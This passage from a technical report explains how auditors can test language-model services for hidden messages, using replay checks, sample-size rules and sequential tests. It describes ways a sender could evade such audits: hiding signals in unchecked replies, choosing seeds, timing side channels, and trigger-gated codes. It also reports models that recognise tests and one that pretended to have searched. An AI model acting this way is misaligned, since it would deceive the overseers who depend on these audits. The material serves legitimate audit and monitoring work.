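An operator may replay only some of the traffic. If the verifier replays each reply with probability r, and a replay always exposes an altered reply, the chance that all m altered replies go undetected is (1 − r)^m. With r = 1% and m = 300, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

| Altered replies | All escape when 1% are replayed | All escape when 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
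| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% |
| 300 | 5% | 2 × 10^−14 |

The formula does not include total traffic. At a 1% replay rate, a service that sends a million replies a day would replay 10,000 of them, but 300 altered replies would be just as likely to escape detection as on a service with a tenth of the traffic and the same rate. Spot checks therefore work well against the theft of a whole model, which takes a very large number of replies, but poorly against the theft of a key that fits into three replies.

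Replays may also miss some altered replies. If 1% of replies are altered and a replay detects an altered reply only half the time, the chance that 300 random replays detect none rises from 5% to 22%, and it takes about 600 replays to bring it back to 5%. When a single altered reply is not enough evidence, the auditor needs several in the sample. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, at the same 1% rate, 460 random draws have a 99% chance of including at least one altered reply, but it takes 12,460 draws to have the same chance of including at least 100.

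Replaying only a sample of replies also delays detection. If an attacker altered every reply and the auditor needed to replay 14 of them, about 1,400 would have gone out by then at a 1% replay rate. To stop a short secret from leaking, the operator would have to replay every reply before releasing it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this option, with the service generating a new reply whenever one fails. Even then, the secret could leak through replies that pass.

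### What the auditor has to trust

The limit on hidden information holds only if several other parts of the system are secure. The log must contain exactly what was sent out and be protected from later changes. Otherwise an attacker could log a legitimate reply and send a different one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing cryptographic hashes of the records in several places so that changes can be detected.

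The verification server needs the right weights and code, and the attacker must not control it. It can be slower and simpler than the servers that handle customers, which makes it easier to protect. The attacker must also be unable to predict or influence which replies the server will check, or they will hide the message in the unchecked ones.

The method does not cover side channels, such as the delay between tokens. A server can send every token correctly and still transmit a message by pausing after some of them, and replay will not detect it.

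The seeds must also come from a source that the sender cannot influence. In the example of the sixteen greetings, a server that could choose its seed would try new ones until the greeting fell into the right group, which takes two attempts on average. The reply would still match its recorded seed. Rinberg and colleagues' threat model lets outside attackers set the seeds of their own requests, which contradicts their assumption that no adversary may influence seeds.

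Finally, the verifier has to reproduce the service's sampling method. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Both teams explain how to extend replay to this case, but neither has tested the extension.

### Messages produced by the weights

Replay detects tampering with a model's inference, but not hidden messages that the model itself produces. Suppose a model has learned to reveal a secret bit from its prompt by choosing between the two groups of greetings. The trusted copy has the same weights and prompt, so it calculates the same probabilities and picks the same greeting. Every token therefore matches, even though the receiver learns the secret. Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their scheme does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

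The formula for the limit allows for this because it takes the prompt as given. It limits what a reply can reveal about secrets that are not in the prompt, such as data an attacker has put on the server, and it assumes that the weights are the approved ones. A reply can reveal any amount about its own prompt and still pass. Most of the hidden signals in the earlier experiments would also pass, including codewords in a model's reasoning and traits in lists of numbers. So would the messages OpenAI's agents posted to their shared board in July 2026, since the models wrote them through ordinary sampling.

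Replaying the text on an older copy of the model could reveal a code that later training introduced, but ordinary training also changes the probabilities. The auditor would again have to compare two distributions and decide which differences came from ordinary training.

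## Planning an audit with rare triggers, repeated tests and dependent samples

Most of the sample sizes so far assume that hidden information appears in every reply or at a steady rate. A model may instead hide a message only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular company's name. The auditor then has to draw enough prompts that at least one is likely to contain the trigger.

### The rule of three

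Suppose a model hides information in its outputs on a fraction p of prompts, and the auditor has a perfect detector. The probability that n independent samples contain no hidden information is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, or about 3. An auditor who finds no hidden information in n samples can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

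If the detector catches only a share s of the cases, each sample produces a hit with probability ps, and the auditor needs 3/(ps) samples.

| Limit on p | Samples with a perfect detector | Samples if the detector misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million |

The auditor can measure s by planting messages. If the detector catches all 50 planted messages, s is at least 94%, with 95% confidence, but only for the codes the auditor planted.

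If the auditor can investigate and dismiss each false alarm, the only effect is extra work. Otherwise, the auditor has to show that the alarm rate is no higher than an honest model's. With a 1% false positive rate, ruling out an increase of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 10.7 million samples instead of 30,000, because the number of samples grows as 1/p², where p is the increase in the alarm rate. The same scaling applies to a sender who disturbs a small share p of tokens.

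Finding no hits sets an upper limit on p but does not estimate it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that sometimes wrote insecure code for comparing passwords and similar secrets. In 2,000 attempts each, the original model and a version trained to be safer typically produced no failures. This put both rates below about 1 in 670 but did not show whether the training had helped.

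The limit also applies only to prompts like those the auditor sampled. If the trigger is a random 12-digit number, ordinary prompts will almost never contain it. The auditor's certificate would be correct for ordinary prompts, but the sender could still use the trigger at will. Finding the trigger by trying every 12-digit number could take up to a trillion prompts.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

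Several methods estimate rates well below 1/n by using more information than a count of hits. They all require a way to recognise or score the behaviour, so they work better for a known signal, such as a particular codeword, than for an unknown code.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each test prompt produces the behaviour. They fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in a million (10⁶) replies, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and they assume that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 replies, and the riskiest of 100,000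 about once in 60.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and the team did not test what happens when the distributions differ.

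A behaviour can also be rare among replies to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

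They used importance sampling to avoid drawing that many replies. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/2,000 of a hit. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the estimate applies only to the exact prompt tested. Harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

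Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training. They reverse the change until failures become common, measure how fast the failure rate is changing at that point, and extrapolate back to the real model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. But on longer programs, one estimate was about eight times too low. Importance sampling from the same outputs was up to 77 times too low, because the altered model seldom wrote the kinds of faulty program that the real one produced. An auditor can't detect this problem without the large direct count that the method is meant to replace.

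An auditor with only text access can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score every reply for severity, keep the prompts with the worst scores, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each of four stages keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. They estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts are strings of tokens built from random numbers, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

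An auditor can use these estimates to decide where to look, but they lack the guarantee of the rule of three because they depend on a trend continuing, or on an altered model failing in the same ways as the real one.

### Why 300 tokens are not 300 samples

The tokens in a reply are related. A reply about cooking uses kitchen words throughout, so its hundredth token adds less new evidence than a token from another reply would. If m tokens have an average correlation of ρ between pairs, their average is only as precise as the average of

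m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. This is the effective sample size. For 300 tokens and a correlation of 0.02, it is 300/6.98, or about 43. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 50 here, however long the reply.

In the earlier example of a sender who disturbs 1% of tokens, the auditor needed 108,000 independent tokens, or 216 replies of 500 tokens each. If the correlation between tokens in the same reply is 0.02, each reply counts as only about 45 independent tokens, so the auditor needs about 2,400 replies. The auditor can avoid estimating the correlation by calculating one score per reply and measuring how much the scores vary.

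Replies can also depend on one another. If a trigger in the prompt always causes hiding, ten replies to the same prompt provide no more evidence than one, so the 30,000 samples in the table have to come from 30,000 separately drawn prompts. If the auditor draws individual replies at random from a fixed log, the rule of three holds even when the logged replies are dependent, because the draws themselves are independent. The rule fails if the auditor draws 3,000 conversations and counts all ten replies in each as separate samples.

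### A thousand tests at once

An auditor who tests 1,000 prompts separately, with a 5% false positive rate per test, can expect 50 false alarms from an honest model. Likewise, out of 1,000 certificates that each hold with 95% confidence, as many as 50 could be false on average.

The auditor can keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% by dividing that rate by the number of tests, as in the earlier search over watermark keys. This Bonferroni correction leaves a false-alarm rate of 0.005% for each prompt. For a normally distributed test statistic, the alarm threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.89 standard deviations, and the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many samples per prompt to keep the power at 95%. A permutation test also needs more shuffles, because the smallest p-value it can give with 999 shuffles is 0.1%. Reaching 0.005% takes at least 19,999.

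The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests. It then flags that prompt and every prompt ranked before it. For example, if the 40th smallest of 1,000 p-values is below 0.002 and no later one meets its own limit, the procedure flags 40 prompts. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the flagged prompts are false alarms on average. This is good enough for choosing prompts to investigate further. An auditor who wants to state that a particular prompt triggers hiding should use Bonferroni or retest the prompt on fresh samples.

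### Looking after every sample

Checking the results repeatedly is another form of multiple testing. Suppose an auditor plans to certify that p is below 1 in 10,000 after 30,000 samples without a hit, but gets one hit. With one hit, the corresponding limit on p is 4.74/n, so the auditor might continue to 47,400 samples and certify if no second hit appears. Each rule alone has a 5% chance of producing a false certificate, but an auditor who uses the second as a fallback has a 7.6% chance.

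A sequential test lets the auditor check the evidence at any time. Suppose the auditor puts a random secret bit in each prompt. A program then reads the reply, without access to the bit, and assigns a probability to each of the bit's possible values. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply the auditor multiplies it by twice the probability the program assigned to the true value. If replies do not depend on the bit, the average multiplier is exactly 1, whatever the program does. The chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20 by Ville's inequality, as in the replay tests, so the auditor can raise an alarm at 20 however often they check.

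In an earlier example, the first word of a reply matches the secret 90% of the time. A program that uses this pattern to guess the secret multiplies the evidence by 1.8 after each correct guess and by 0.2 after each wrong one. Six correct guesses in a row provide enough evidence, and on average it takes about nine replies. An auditor who does not know the code can let the program learn from earlier replies, since the guarantee requires only that the program set its probabilities before it receives the current bit.

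An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that averaging e-values, or multiplying independent ones, gives another valid e-value, whereas p-values do not generally stay valid under these operations. An auditor with an e-value for each of 1,000 prompts can therefore average them and raise an alarm if the average reaches 20.

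Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied this approach to changes in toxicity. They sent the same prompts to a baseline model and a possibly altered one, and scored both replies. For each pair of scores b and b′, they multiplied the evidence by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.

Here φ is a small neural network with outputs between −½ and ½, trained only on earlier batches, and ε is the difference the auditor will tolerate. The team used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three small models and saved ten versions of each. With ε set to zero, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples, but the researchers ran only 24 repetitions per model, so the 5% limit rests mainly on the theorem. The test can detect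 only changes that affect the toxicity score, and a hidden message might not affect it.

### Whether the samples represent deployment

Sample size accounts for random error, but an audit can also go wrong because its prompts, tools or settings differ from those in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at OpenAI. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

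Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the live service. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Outside auditors can use public conversations instead of private ones, but this raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

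Large simulations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports a more recent figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This may not have changed its behaviour in every one of those runs, but an auditor can't assume that it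 had no effect.

More samples do not remove this bias. If a model never hides anything while it suspects a test, a larger audit only measures its behaviour under suspicion more precisely. Suppose an auditor draws 30,000 samples, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them but behaves normally in the rest. Only the remaining 1,200 samples count, so finding no hits limits p to 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. Drawing 750,000 samples would restore the original limit, but only if the unsuspecting runs resemble real use, which the audit cannot establish. A more realistic test can help. AISI found that a realistic simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company substantially reduced how often models considered that they were being tested. Auditors can avoid the problem more directly by examining replies the service has already sent to customers.

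### One audit from claim to certificate

Suppose a provider wants to show that nobody tampered with its servers' sampling in November 2026. It claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies were altered. The auditor has the complete log, a trusted copy of the model, and recorded seeds that the servers could not choose. The log records which requests the servers processed together.

The test replays each selected reply and flags any token that rounding noise is unlikely to explain. The auditor reruns flagged replies on the same type of hardware and with the same grouping of requests as the original run, and clears a reply only if every token matches. To measure how often this procedure misses tampering, the auditor alters 200 other replies using several known hiding methods. If the procedure catches 190 of them, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that it catches at least 90% of such alterations.

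That uses half of the 5% error allowance. The other half covers the chance of drawing no detectable altered replies when the claim is false, so the rule of three's ln 20 becomes ln 40, or 3.69. The auditor needs 3.69/(0.001 × 0.9), or about 4,100 replies, drawn individually and at random from the log. The replies were sent before the draw, so neither the model nor the servers could treat the selected ones differently, provided nobody could predict the selection.

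The auditor fixes the sample size and the test in advance, and does not sign if even one reply fails. A service that altered 1 in 10,000 replies would still pass 69% of the time. If the provider sent 10 million replies that month, the claim would leave room for nearly 10,000 altered ones, more than enough to leak a short key. It also would not cover messages that the approved model itself produced, since those pass a replay. If all 4,100 replies pass, the auditor may sign this sentence:

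"With at least 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the replies logged in November 2026 were altered during sampling, provided the log is complete and genuine, the servers could not influence the seeds or predict which replies we would select, and any alterations were at least as easy to detect as the ones we planted."
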